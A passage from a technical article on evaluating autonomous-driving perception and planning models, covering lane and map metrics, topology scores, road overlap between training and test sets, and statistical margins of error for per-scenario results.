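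Measuring in metres removes the distortion. In the 3D lane F-score that OpenLane uses, a predicted line is correct if at least 75% of its points lie within 1.5 metres of the true ones. OpenLane also reports the average position error separately for near road (up to 40 metres ahead) and far road (40 to 100 metres). The 1.5-metre tolerance is generous, given that a wide vehicle on a German motorway has 0.6 metres to spare on each side. The position errors are more informative, but they cover only the lines that the model detected. If a new model misses a difficult line that the old one detected, its average error may well fall.

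### Map elements

Online map models attach a confidence to each predicted element, so their F1 depends on the minimum confidence a team requires. Average precision (AP) doesn't require choosing this threshold. To compute AP, a program ranks the predictions from most to least confident, computes precision and recall after each one, and takes the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

Deciding which predictions are correct requires a distance between two lines. The usual one is the Chamfer distance:

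Chamfer(A, B) = ½ × (average distance from points on A to the nearest point on B + average distance from points on B to the nearest point on A)

The standard procedure computes average precision (AP) at distance thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and averages the three values. The mAP is the mean of these averages over pedestrian crossings, lane dividers and road boundaries, as *Learning to Generate Vectorized Maps at Intersections with Multiple Roadside Cameras* (2025) explains.

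*Beyond Chamfer Distance* (Bencheikh Lehocine, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every predicted element is one metre out of place and one element has its points in the wrong order. With distance limits of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres, the mAP is still a perfect 1.0. Even under the strictest usual limit, a map whose lines are all half a metre off can get a perfect score.

The Fréchet distance takes the order of points into account, so a line drawn backwards scores badly. A program pairs the points of the two lines from start to end, choosing the pairing that keeps the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the distance. But one stray point determines the whole value, however good the rest of the line is.

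Bencheikh Lehocine and colleagues propose a distance that also pairs points in order but adds up all the gaps between them, with a fixed penalty for each unpaired point. They use it in a score that gives partial credit for closeness and separates position errors from missed and false elements. They applied the score to three map models on nuScenes, and missed and false elements accounted for most of the error in all three. For models like these, a team should probably check recall in each scenario before centimetre-level position errors.

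### Connections between lanes

The standard topology score comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *OpenLane-V2*, a benchmark of 2,000 road scenes. The model predicts the centreline of each lane and a confidence for each possible connection. A program matches the centrelines to the true ones, using Fréchet limits of 1, 2 and 3 metres, and then computes:

TOP = average over all true lanes of (sum of the precision at each correct connection / number of true connections)

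Wang and colleagues give the example of a lane that connects to lanes 2, 3, 5 and 8. The model predicts lanes 4, 3, 5, 6 and 7, from most to least confident. The second and third predictions are correct, with precision of 1/2 and 2/3 at those points, so the lane scores (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29. TOP is the average across lanes, so if the other seven lanes in the scene score zero, it is 0.036. The benchmark's overall score averages two TOP scores, one for connections between lanes and one for links from lanes to traffic lights and signs, with the detection scores for lanes and for traffic lights and signs. The benchmark rescales the TOP scores before averaging to give them more weight.

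A low TOP score may come mostly from missed lanes rather than wrong connections, because a model that fails to detect a lane also misses all of that lane's connections. The best model in the original tests, TopoNet, scored 29.2 out of 100 for detecting centrelines and 4.1 for connecting them. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to separate detection errors from connection errors by matching each predicted element to its nearest true one before scoring the connections.

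TOP also depends on the confidence a model assigns to each connection. The original rules discard any connection with a confidence below 0.5. *TopoMaskV2* (2024) criticises this cutoff for removing half of the precision-recall curve. In *TopoMaskV3* (2026), correcting for it raised TopoNet's score on one test set from 6.2 to 12.7, while some other models' scores changed much less. *TopoMLP* (2023) describes a loophole in which raising confidences already above 0.5 to 1.0 moves true connections ahead of false ones in the ranking, which increases the score without changing the predicted road. Two models' TOP scores under a tag are comparable only if the same version of the scoring code produced both and neither team has inflated its confidences.

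### One missed exit under each measure

Suppose the car is in the right-hand lane of a motorway and an exit lane has opened on its right. The scene has three painted lines: the left line of the through lane, the line it shares with the exit lane, and the outer line of the exit lane. A model places the first two perfectly but misses the third, so it also misses the exit lane.

For the topology score, there are also three centrelines: the through lane before the exit, its continuation, and the exit lane that branches off. The model finds the first two and the connection between them. The table is based on the assumptions that the three lines are equally long and belong to the same map class, and that both incoming and outgoing connections count.

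| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TuSimple accuracy | 0.67 | Two-thirds of the marked points are correct |
| F1 (TuSimple, CULane or 3D) | 0.80 | Recall is 0.67 and precision is 1.00 |
| 3D near and far error | 0 metres | The missed line does not enter the average |
| AP for map lines | 0.67 | Precision is 1.00, but recall stops at 0.67 |
| TOP | 0.50 | The three lanes score 0.5, 1 and 0 |
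| F1 for the car's own lane | 1.00 | The test leaves out the missed line |

*Refine Connections, Close the Gap* (2026) suggests comparing a model's TOP score with the highest score possible given the lanes it detected. Here that maximum is 0.50, and the model reached it, so its only errors were in detection.

The same failure lowers F1 less on a wider road. Four through lanes and an exit lane have six lines between them, and missing only the outermost gives an F1 of 0.91, even if the whole segment is tagged "split". A per-tag score can therefore hide a failure at the split, much as an overall score does. To prevent this, annotators can mark which lines belong to the branching lane, and the team can report recall on those lines alone, which is zero in this example.

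### Where the correct answer is uncertain

People are also most likely to disagree about the right answer at splits. An exit lane might begin where the road first widens, where the paint starts or where the lane reaches full width. If the reference line is 60 metres long and a model's line is identical but starts 5 metres later, the Chamfer distance is about 0.1 metres, which is easily close enough to match. The Fréchet distance is 5 metres, so OpenLane-V2 would count the lane as missed. At merges, people can disagree in the same way about where a lane ends.

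Labels taken from a map follow the map's conventions. Wang and colleagues found that the maps behind their benchmark split lane lines according to mapping rules, sometimes where the paint is continuous. They switched to centrelines, which they divided only at intersections, forks and merges. But centrelines are invisible, and at an unmarked junction the labelled one follows a convention about how cars usually turn. A model could predict a slightly wider, drivable turn and still get no credit.

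When lane paint is worn, annotators have to choose between marking only the visible fragments and drawing the full line where it used to run. Marking only the fragments penalises a model that correctly infers the missing pieces, while drawing the full line penalises one that reports only what is visible.

Labels copied from a map also shift if the recording car's estimated position or heading was wrong. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) studies this problem. A heading error of half a degree shifts a label by 0.44 metres if it is 50 metres ahead of the car, which is nearly all the error that the strictest AP limit allows, even if the model makes no mistake.

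As with tags, two people can label the same sample of splits, merges and worn markings to check how well they agree. If their lines are typically 0.3 metres apart, a difference of 0.2 metres between two models is weak evidence that one is more accurate. If the labellers disagree about where an exit lane starts, it is reasonable to leave the disputed stretch unscored.

### Scores by distance ahead

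*Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* points out that the usual AP gives a line beside the car the same weight as one at the edge of the map. It proposes dividing the area around the car into rings and measuring the position error in each. *AMap* (2025) separates the area ahead from the area behind, because errors in the two affect later driving tasks differently. The standard map area reaches 30 metres in each direction, so half of it is road the car has already passed.

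Stopping in the earlier example takes 99 metres, which is farther than both those 30 metres and OpenLane-V2's 50. OpenLane-V2 also loosens its limits for distant lanes, by up to about 20% in the examples it gives. This is understandable because distant lanes are harder to detect, but it makes a decline in scores with distance look smaller. A team could use the same limit at every distance and report recall for each tag from 0 to 30, 30 to 60 and 60 to 100 metres.

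### Whether a better score means better driving

All these measures compare detected lines with labelled ones. Sato and Chen tested whether such measures predict how well a car stays in its lane. They labelled the left and right lane lines in 100 one-second highway clips, 2,000 frames in all, and ran four lane detectors on them. OpenPilot's controller turned the detected lines into steering, a simple motion model moved a simulated car, and software warped the recorded images to match the car's new position. This process repeated 20 times per clip. The driving error was the largest distance between the car and the lane centre during that second.

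| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Driving error | Correlation between accuracy and driving error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.21 m | −0.65 |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.18 m | −0.58 |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.21 m | −0.57 |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 m | −0.60 |

Driving error is measured in metres and smaller is better, so a useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with it. For any one detector, clips with higher accuracy tended to have smaller driving errors. Sato and Chen interpret the negative correlations as a sign that raising accuracy may have made driving worse, which seems to be a mistake.

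The comparison between detectors is stronger evidence for the team's case. PolyLaneNet's accuracy was 15 points below SCNN's, but it kept the car in the lane just as well. After the team trained all four detectors on extra clips, their accuracy was 0.92 or 0.93, but their driving error ranged from 0.13 to 0.20 metres. Accuracy predicted fairly well which clips would be difficult for a given detector, but it was a poor guide to which detector to choose.

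The researchers' proposed substitute, PSLD, needs only one labelled image. It simulates one steering step using the detected lines, then steers by the true lane centre and records the largest deviation. In ordinary driving it did no better than accuracy. Its average correlation with driving was 0.59, against −0.60 for accuracy. When the researchers placed patches on the road to mislead the detectors, PSLD's correlation was above 0.9, while accuracy's mostly disappeared. Accuracy may therefore be least reliable in unusual conditions, although painted patches are not much like glare or rain. The clips are also very short. A car at 48 km/h covers 13 metres in a second, so the test provides little evidence about lines further ahead.

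The Lane Safety Metric in *LSM*, from Gamerdinger and colleagues, starts from what an error could lead to. It gives each frame a score from 0 to 1, based on the worse of two results:

- **Range.** The score is 1 if the model detects both lines far enough ahead for the car to stop. Otherwise it depends on the speed left after braking over the detected distance, and is 0 above 16.7 metres per second.
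- **Sideways position.** The score falls from 1 to 0.8 as the detected lane centre moves away from the true one, up to 80% of the available margin. Beyond that, it depends on how severe a collision in the neighbouring lane or on the pavement could be.

In one test case, a car travels at 27.8 metres per second and the model detects the left line for only 30 metres. Precision is about 100% and recall about 75%, but the safety score is 0 because the car would still be travelling at 17.9 metres per second after braking over those 30 metres. In simulated scenes, LaneATT had similar F1 scores on one motorway (0.83) and in one town (0.80), but its average safety score was 0.96 on the motorway and 0.59 in the town. In the town, the right edge of the lane was a curb, and in some frames the model failed to detect the lane at all.

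Gamerdinger and colleagues tested only two detectors on ten simulated scenes, each ten seconds long, and did not check whether low scores led to worse driving. The metric also covers only the car's own lane. In the exit example, it would give a score close to 1 if the two detected lines extended far enough, even if the route required the car to leave the motorway.

Shan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Under Scrutiny*, argue that accuracy in single frames misses another problem, which is that a line may jump about or disappear from one frame to the next. They compared pairs of frames up to two frames apart and scored each map element on whether it stayed detected, kept its position and kept its shape:

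stability = presence × (0.7 × position + 0.3 × shape)

The presence score is 1 if the element is above the confidence limit in both frames or below it in both, and 0.5 if it is above the limit in only one. Across 42 models and variants on nuScenes, more accurate models were often not more stable. A version of MapTR that uses earlier frames had an mAP of 51.3 and a stability score of 66.6 out of 100, while a version of StreamMapNet had an mAP of 51.2 and a stability score of 94.4. Training MapTR for longer raised its mAP from 44.1 to 50.5 but lowered its stability from 71.6 to 68.2.

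Stability does not measure accuracy, so a line that is always a metre out of place counts as perfectly stable. An exit lane that stays below the confidence limit in both frames also gets a full score for presence. Shan and colleagues illustrate how flicker could mislead a planner but do not measure that effect. The value of their printed formula for position increases with jitter, which contradicts their description, so a team would need their code to reproduce the score.

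Of the three, simulated lane keeping comes closest to answering the question, because it measures where the car goes. A team could run longer simulations on each tagged segment and, at exits, run one for each route the car might take. The Lane Safety Metric is most useful for finding frames where the detected range is too short for the car's speed. Stability is worth reporting alongside recall under each tag, but not in place of it.

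### Models that output only a path

For an end-to-end model, the simplest measure is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took:

average displacement error = (1/T) × sum over T time steps of the distance between the planned and driven positions

*Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) measures it over 2.5, 5 and 6.4 seconds. This is an open-loop test, in which the recorded car does not follow the model's plan. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the model directs and generates the next images from its new position. For its closed-loop tests, the paper counts a car as off-road if its outline touches a road edge while it is not fully within the lane area. It counts a car as in the wrong lane if the car's heading differs from its lane's direction by more than 120 degrees. This definition catches driving against traffic but not taking an exit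 by mistake.

Displacement error penalises all differences from the human driver, including harmless ones. It also seems to predict closed-loop driving badly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven models and found no significant link between the two (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.43). The model with the smallest displacement error had the second-worst driving score.

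The NAVSIM benchmark scores the quality of a four-second path with a composite called PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether it keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. Because the rest of the score is multiplied by NC and DAC, a path that leaves the road scores zero. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and closed-loop driving scores, although for only eight models, with results gathered from several papers. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone, 0.71 for staying on the drivable area and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. SafeDrive, the model with the best collision and drivable-area scores, came third on PDMS but fifth in closed-loop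 driving, where it lost points for going too slowly.

PDMS can fail to penalize mistakes that matter at an exit. A car that drifts halfway into the exit lane is still on drivable road and may lose no points. The extended version, EPDMS, adds lane keeping, but with a weight of only 2 out of 16, so a car that fails on lane keeping and does everything else perfectly would still score 0.875.

Each path gets its own PDMS, so a team can average the scores under each tag and combine those averages by share of paths, as recall is combined by share of lines. The team also needs to report the components of the score, because two models can have the same average when only one has a problem that could put the car into a barrier. For example, a model that scores 0.8 on progress but leaves the road on one path in ten averages 0.83 if its other components are all 1. A model that never leaves the road but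 scores 0.6 on progress gets the same average.

Even with the parts separated, a bad path is harder to diagnose than a missed lane line. A model that drifts toward a ramp may have failed to recognise the split, misread the route, copied the many human drivers who took that exit, or made room for a truck. A tag narrows down where the failure happens, but the path score cannot distinguish between these causes. Some models, such as openpilot's, still predict lane lines for display, which can help diagnose the failure. If the lines are wrong in the same segments as the path, perception is a likely cause. If they are correct, the cause may lie elsewhere, although the path could still depend on road features that the display does not show.

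## Keeping test roads apart from training roads

Any of these scores can be too high if the test recordings come from roads that are also in the training set. A network trained on fifty drives past the same exit can learn the details of that exit. Its recall on test segments tagged "split" may be high, even though it would miss the lane at an exit that isn't in the training set.

### How a network memorises a place

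In training, the network adjusts its weights until it can produce the correct lanes from the camera images, and it can use anything in those images. If the same office building always appears beside an exit, the building is as good a clue to the exit lane as the lane markings. On a later drive, the network can recognise the building and reproduce the exit lane even if a truck is hiding the lane. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, compare this to finding the car's position in a stored map and reading the lanes from it.

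Their example comes from MapTR, an online map model. On one nuScenes frame, it drew a branch to a parallel road that no camera image showed, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. MapTR uses the images from a single moment, so it could not have seen either earlier in the drive. After training on other roads, the same model drew neither. A single example is not conclusive, because a model can sometimes infer a hidden line from the width of the road.

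Memorising training roads can distort scores for weather tags as well as road tags. A network that recognises the buildings from training may score well in heavy rain even if it can't detect the lane lines.

### How much of the test road is familiar

The standard splits of most public datasets assign each drive entirely to training or test. That works for detecting cars and pedestrians, which are different on every pass, but the road stays the same. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the areas that the training and validation drives covered in nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and in Argoverse 2, recorded in six US cities. Lilja and colleagues measured the distance from each test frame to the nearest training frame. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) did much the same for NAVSIMv1, the original version of the NAVSIM path benchmark.

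| Dataset | What the figure measures | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Validation area (within 30 m of the car) also in training | 85% |
| Argoverse 2 | The same | 54% |
| nuScenes | Test frames within 5 m of a training frame | 85.5% |
| Argoverse 2 | The same | 41.9% |
| NAVSIMv1 | Test scenes within 4 m of a training scene | 89.6% |

Overlap can also create differences between tags. Suppose a network finds 85% of the lane lines on familiar roads and 40% on new ones, whatever the layout. If 90% of the "split" segments are on familiar roads but only 50% of the "curve" segments are, measured recall is 81% for splits and 63% for curves. The team would conclude that curves are the weak point, although the network handles both equally well.

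### Map scores on new roads

Yuan and colleagues retrained several map models on nuScenes with most of the overlap between training and test roads removed, and the scores fell by about half. Their own model's mAP fell from 62.9 to 33.9 out of 100, and MapTR's from 48.7 to 20.9. Lilja and colleagues found a similar drop for MapTRv2, from 72.7 to 26.2. On Argoverse 2, which covers more ground and had less overlap, MapTRv2 fell only from 65.3 to 55.2.

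Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its validation score by up to 24.9 points on the standard split, but by at most 0.7 points when the validation roads were separate from the training roads. The extra frames showed the same places, so they helped mainly when the test included those places.

Road topology scores also fall when the test roads are new. *TopoMaskV3* splits the Argoverse 2 part of OpenLane-V2 by location in four ways and uses a score that combines finding centrelines with connecting them. Averaged over the four splits, the score fell by 42% to 43% for the three versions of the model. Three of the splits put the test roads in different cities. The fourth uses new roads in the same cities, where the score fell by about 35%.

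The order of the models can change too. TopoBDA, a competing model, beat TopoMaskV3 by 51.7 to 50.1 on the standard division but lost by 27.3 to 28.5 on separate roads. The two comparisons use slightly different formulas, so only the models' order can be compared between them, not their scores. Newer models still score lower on separate roads. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds satellite images to the camera input and reaches an mAP of 84.9 on the standard nuScenes division but 54.9 on separate roads.

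All of these comparisons change the test roads along with the training roads, so some of the drop could come from harder test roads or from training data that happens to suit those roads less well.

### The same scenes with different training roads

Poh and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing pairs of models on the same scenes. They divided the four NAVSIMv1 cities into regions and assigned each region to training, validation or test, which cut the share of test scenes within 4 metres of a training scene from 89.6% to 0.2%. Each part included all four cities and rarer places such as roundabouts and drop-off zones. They trained four driving models on both the original division and the new one, then compared the two versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. Many of these scenes were in places that the original training set, but not the new one, covered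 through other drives.

Three of the four models use cameras, and one of those also uses lidar. The fourth, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's motion and route command, so it cannot recognise a place. The table gives PDMS, NAVSIM's composite path score, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns split the loss by whether an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction.

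| Model | Original division | Separate roads | Loss | Loss where a training drive passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the change of training data matters without any memory of places. The other three lost more, mostly where a training drive had passed. Elsewhere, the original versions were no better than the new ones. LTF did better there after training on separate roads, but that gain came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. There is also less evidence for places without a training drive, with only 1,172 scenes, 739 of them in Singapore.

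Much of the loss came from complete failures. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%, and leaving the road by half a metre or more accounted for almost half of its lost points. At one wide Boston intersection without lane markings, the original versions of LTF and DiffusionDrive followed the path taken in the training drives. The version of LTF trained on separate roads turned right and drove off the drivable area.

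Scoring each version on its own test set would have hidden most of this, because the two test sets contain different mixes of cities and scenes. Scored that way, the three sensor-based models lost only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and Ego-MLP gained 2.3.

DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map of their surroundings, and about 65% of the map is outside the cameras' view or hidden behind something. When trained on the original division, DiffusionDrive predicted the road almost as well out of view (IoU 0.65) as in view (0.66). When trained on roads separate from the test roads, it scored 0.48 out of view and 0.54 in view. The model trained on the original division predicted lane centrelines slightly better out of view than in view, which is hard to explain unless it had memorised the roads.

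A model can memorise places without being trained on a map task. Removing that task from training left the gap between the two versions at about 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive and widened it for LTF. DrivoR, which has no map task, still lost 3.4 points.

On nuScenes, Poh and colleagues tested SparseDrive, which predicts a map, other road users and a path. When the test roads were separate from the training roads, its mapping mAP fell by 59%, from 55.1 to 22.3, and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. In one Singapore scene, the original version drew a drop-off zone before it came into view. The two versions were tested on different scenes, though, and SparseDrive's score for detecting other road users also fell, from 41.8 to 32.8. Memory of the road is unlikely to explain the drop in detection, so part of the drop in mapping probably comes from the change of data.

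### The Pittsburgh experiments

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had come to a different conclusion about DrivoR. They first replaced its current camera images with stored image features from earlier drives past the same place. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 using its cameras and 72.9 using neither cameras nor stored features. Information about the place, together with the car's current motion and route command, was nearly enough for a top score.

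Löwens and colleagues then checked whether the ordinary camera-based DrivoR had memorised such information in training. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested only on Pittsburgh, the model's EPDMS, the extended version of the path score, rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Holding out two towns in Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, barely changed the driving score, which went from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for the model's performance.

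Poh and colleagues replied by repeating the Pittsburgh test with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded NAVSIMv1 scenes. When trained without Pittsburgh data, both models scored about 11 points lower there and less than one point lower in the other cities. Ego-MLP scored 3.3 points lower in Pittsburgh.

The two experiments differ in scenes and models. Löwens and colleagues used NAVSIMv2, which scores a path on a recorded scene and then on computer-rendered views from positions off the recorded route, and they tested only DrivoR. Poh and colleagues did not run the rendered stage or train DrivoR without Pittsburgh. In their experiment, DiffusionDrive and LTF lost 19 and 16 EPDMS points on the recorded stage. Rendered views may look different enough from the training images that the model does not recognise the place, but neither team tested this.

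For tests on recorded roads, Poh and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their main comparison uses the same scenes for both versions and finds the losses where training drives had passed. It includes DrivoR, which lost 9.1 points at familiar places in Pittsburgh. The result from Löwens and colleagues is a good reason not to assume the same losses in simulation.

### Dividing the roads before choosing segments

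A team should divide the roads before selecting test segments by tag. If it picks tagged segments at random, one drive past an exit can easily end up in training and another drive past the same exit in test. Teams usually draw regions on a map and assign each one to training, validation (for choosing settings during development) or test. Each frame then goes into the set assigned to the region where it was recorded. If a drive crosses a border, the team can cut the recording there and keep both pieces, as Lilja and colleagues did for nuScenes.

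Regions also need a gap between them. A map that reaches 30 metres ahead and behind shares some road with any frame less than 60 metres away. For a model with a forward range of 100 metres, cars approaching a border from opposite sides would need a gap of 200 metres. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* describes a dataset with at least 40 metres between training and validation scenes and 50 metres around test scenes. Its makers also withhold the test maps so that other teams cannot train on them.

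A little overlap at the borders between training and test areas may not matter for an overall score. When Lilja and colleagues removed the test frames within 60 metres of a training frame, MapTRv2's test score fell only from 26.2 to 25.8. Overlap could matter more for a tag that covers only a few places, so borders should not run through an exit or a merge.

The team should state how it measured any remaining overlap, because different methods give different figures. Yuan and colleagues reported 11% overlap for their nuScenes division, measured by area within 30 metres of the car. *MapLightning* (2026) gives 2.1% for the same division because it counts only frames within 5 metres of a training frame. *MapLightning* itself uses the division from Lilja and colleagues, where the figure is 0.9%.

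### Keeping every tag in every part

Once the regions are drawn, the team should count how often each tag occurs in each part. Lilja and colleagues drew small regions so that weather, time of day and type of neighbourhood stayed in proportion. They criticised an earlier nuScenes division for using large, similar neighbourhoods, which left too little variety in each part. Even a careful division can shift the balance. Poh and colleagues' division raised Las Vegas's share of the test scenes from 33.5% to 55.6%.

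For road layouts, the number of distinct places matters more than the number of segments, because three hundred segments recorded at three exits show the layouts of only those three exits.

Rare layouts are the hardest to divide between training and testing. Suppose a city has four left-hand exits in four different regions, and each region has a 15% chance of going to the test part. The chance that the test part gets none of them is 0.85 to the fourth power, or 52%. If all four go to the test part, the network never trains on a left-hand exit in that city, and a low score may only reflect the lack of training examples. Putting two exits in each part avoids both problems but leaves only two for testing.

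One solution is to train four models, each with a different exit held out, and test each model on the exit it has not seen. Lilja and colleagues used this method, called cross-validation, with whole cities and districts. Results can vary considerably between held-out areas: on Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored 40.5, 48.8 and 47.2 on three groups of cities. Cross-validation requires training several models, and it evaluates the training method rather than the final model, since the model that goes into the car will probably have trained on all four exits. Left-hand exits recorded in another city can test that final model, although differences in paint and signs may affect the result.

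### Separate scores for familiar and new roads

The team can also keep some drives through the training regions out of training and use them to score each tag on familiar roads. The table shows an example of such a report, with invented figures.

| Tag | Recall, familiar roads | Recall, new roads | New places tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.91 | 0.87 | 60 |
| Split | 0.86 | 0.52 | 11 |
| Left-hand exit | 0.84 | 0.30 | 2 |

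A single score for "split" would have been between 0.52 and 0.86, depending on how many of the test exits were familiar. The low score for left-hand exits is a reason to collect more data on such exits, but two places are too few to estimate recall at left-hand exits in general.

Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) reported results this way in *AerialFusionMapNet*, for a map model that uses aerial photographs. On the standard nuScenes split, with a map area of 100 by 50 metres, the model scored an mAP of 90.1 inside the training area and 39.3 outside it, although only a few hundred frames lay outside. With a smaller map area, it scored 54.0 outside the training area, close to the 54.7 it reached when trained and tested on separate roads. Sorting an existing test set by location can therefore give a reasonable first estimate without retraining. On NAVSIMv1, this sorting would leave only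 about a tenth of the test scenes, too few for most tags.

Which score matters more depends on where the vehicle will drive. A robotaxi that stays in one city mostly meets roads from its training data, so the familiar-road score is relevant, at least until a road crew moves an exit or repaints the lanes. If customers can drive a car anywhere, its perception system needs to score well on roads outside the training data.

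The two scores can also differ because the new roads are harder. To check, the team can train a second model on data that also includes other drives through the test regions, then run both models on the same held-out drives. If the second model does much better at the splits, training on those places explains much of the gap. If both do badly, the splits are probably difficult.

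## Comparing scores between scenarios

In the last table, recall on new roads was 0.87 on curves and 0.52 at splits, but the score for splits came from only 11 places. If each place counts as one success or failure, the 95% confidence interval for recall at splits runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. A low score under a tag may reflect a real weakness, chance, or some other condition that often accompanies the tag.

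### Frames from one segment are near copies

Suppose a test set has 40 segments tagged "split", each 200 frames long, and the network finds the exit lane in 70% of the 8,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the 95% margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 8,000) = 0.010, or 1 point

Consecutive frames are far from independent. At 20 frames a second, 200 frames cover ten seconds of one approach to one exit, and a network that misses the lane in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

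The design effect measures how much this matters. It is the true variance of a score divided by the variance the score would have if all the observations were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which comes from Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of frames per segment, or the average number if segments differ in length. The within-segment correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that lies between segments. It is 0 if frames from one segment are no more alike than frames from different segments, and 1 if all frames in a segment have the same result.

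With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5. The 8,000 frames carry about as much information as 80 independent ones, so the margin of error is 10 points instead of 1.

Labelling more frames from the same 40 segments hardly helps. Ten frames per segment would be equivalent to 73 independent frames, and labelling more could never raise that figure above 80. Adding 40 new segments and labelling ten frames in each of the 80 segments would be equivalent to 145 independent frames.

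A large number of samples can contain little independent data. *A Comparison of Lane Marking Detection Quality and View Range* (2021), a study from Zagreb and Graz, compared a commercial lane camera's performance by day and by night, using about 2.65 million samples from four rural roads in Croatia. The camera processed 15 images a second, but the researchers recorded its output 100 times a second, so each image probably entered the data six or seven times.

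The size of the effect varies widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it for language-model tests that ask several questions about each passage of text. On one reading test, the standard error (the typical random error in a score) was 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages and 0.44 without. On another, allowing for them raised the standard error by only about 10%. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) works through a case closer to driving, in which a moving vehicle takes 1,000 consecutive scans and the position errors of neighbouring scans have a correlation of 0.99. The correct margin of error is 13 times wider than the one calculated by treating the scans as independent.

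The design effect can also differ between measures, so a team can't estimate it once and reuse it for all of them. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a question about the median and about 621 for a question about the 95th percentile. Recall at splits and the share of frames with a position error above one metre could likewise have different design effects.

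### Resampling whole segments or drives

The bootstrap gives a margin of error without a separate estimate of ρ. A program draws 40 segments at random with replacement from the original 40, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every frame of each drawn segment and recomputes the score. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the confidence interval. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses this procedure on nuScenes, where the 6,019 validation frames come from only 150 scenes. F1 depends on pooled counts, so the program has to add up the matched, missed and false lines again in each draw.

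Segments are the right unit only if they are independent. One rainy drive may supply six split segments, all seen through the same wet windscreen, so it is safer to draw whole drives, as Poh and colleagues did in their comparison of familiar and new roads. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) computes intervals for changes in driving scores both by scene and by drive, and marks a change as unsupported if either interval includes zero. Four of the changes it discusses had drive-level intervals that included zero. For a road layout, the team should also try drawing places. If the 40 segments show only eight exits, there are only eight units to draw.

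With so few units, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, and listing the result at each exit may be more honest. The bootstrap also fails if the network succeeds in every segment, because every resample then gives a perfect score and the interval has no width.

### Two software versions on the same segments

In the example at the start, a new model raised overall recall but lowered recall at splits from 0.45 to 0.25. Suppose both figures came from 40 segments, each at a different exit and with one exit lane to find.

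| | New model finds the lane | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model finds the lane** | 9 | 9 |
| **Old model misses it** | 1 | 21 |

The old model found 18 lanes and the new one found 10, a fall of 20 points. Both models saw the same exits, so their results can be compared segment by segment. They had the same result in 30 segments, and the old model was right in nine of the ten where they differed. Treating the results as if they came from two separate test sets wastes this information and gives a margin of error slightly above 20 points, so the interval includes zero.

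If the models were equally good, each of those ten segments would be equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as nine to one in either direction, which is 2 × (1 + 10) / 1,024, or 0.021. The margin on the paired difference is about 14 points, which puts the fall between 6 and 34 points.

Pairing helps because some exits are hard for both models. Miller gives the general formula:

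variance of difference = variance of score A + variance of score B − 2 × covariance

The covariance is large when the two models do well and badly on the same segments, as successive versions of one network usually do. For scores with many frames per segment, the team can bootstrap both versions with the same draws. *CGOcc* (2026), which compares models that label the space around a vehicle, uses the same draws for every model and every group of data. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) gets a p-value by doubling the share of draws in which the difference has the opposite sign from the observed difference.

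Even with pairing, many published rankings are partly noise. *PlanContext* (2026) ranked 23 driving models on 5,911 scenes. From second to seventh place, every interval for the difference between neighbouring models included zero.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two versions are equally good, since a small test can miss a large fall. Miller's sample-size formula shows how large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level:

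segments needed = 7.85 × variance of the per-segment difference / (difference)²

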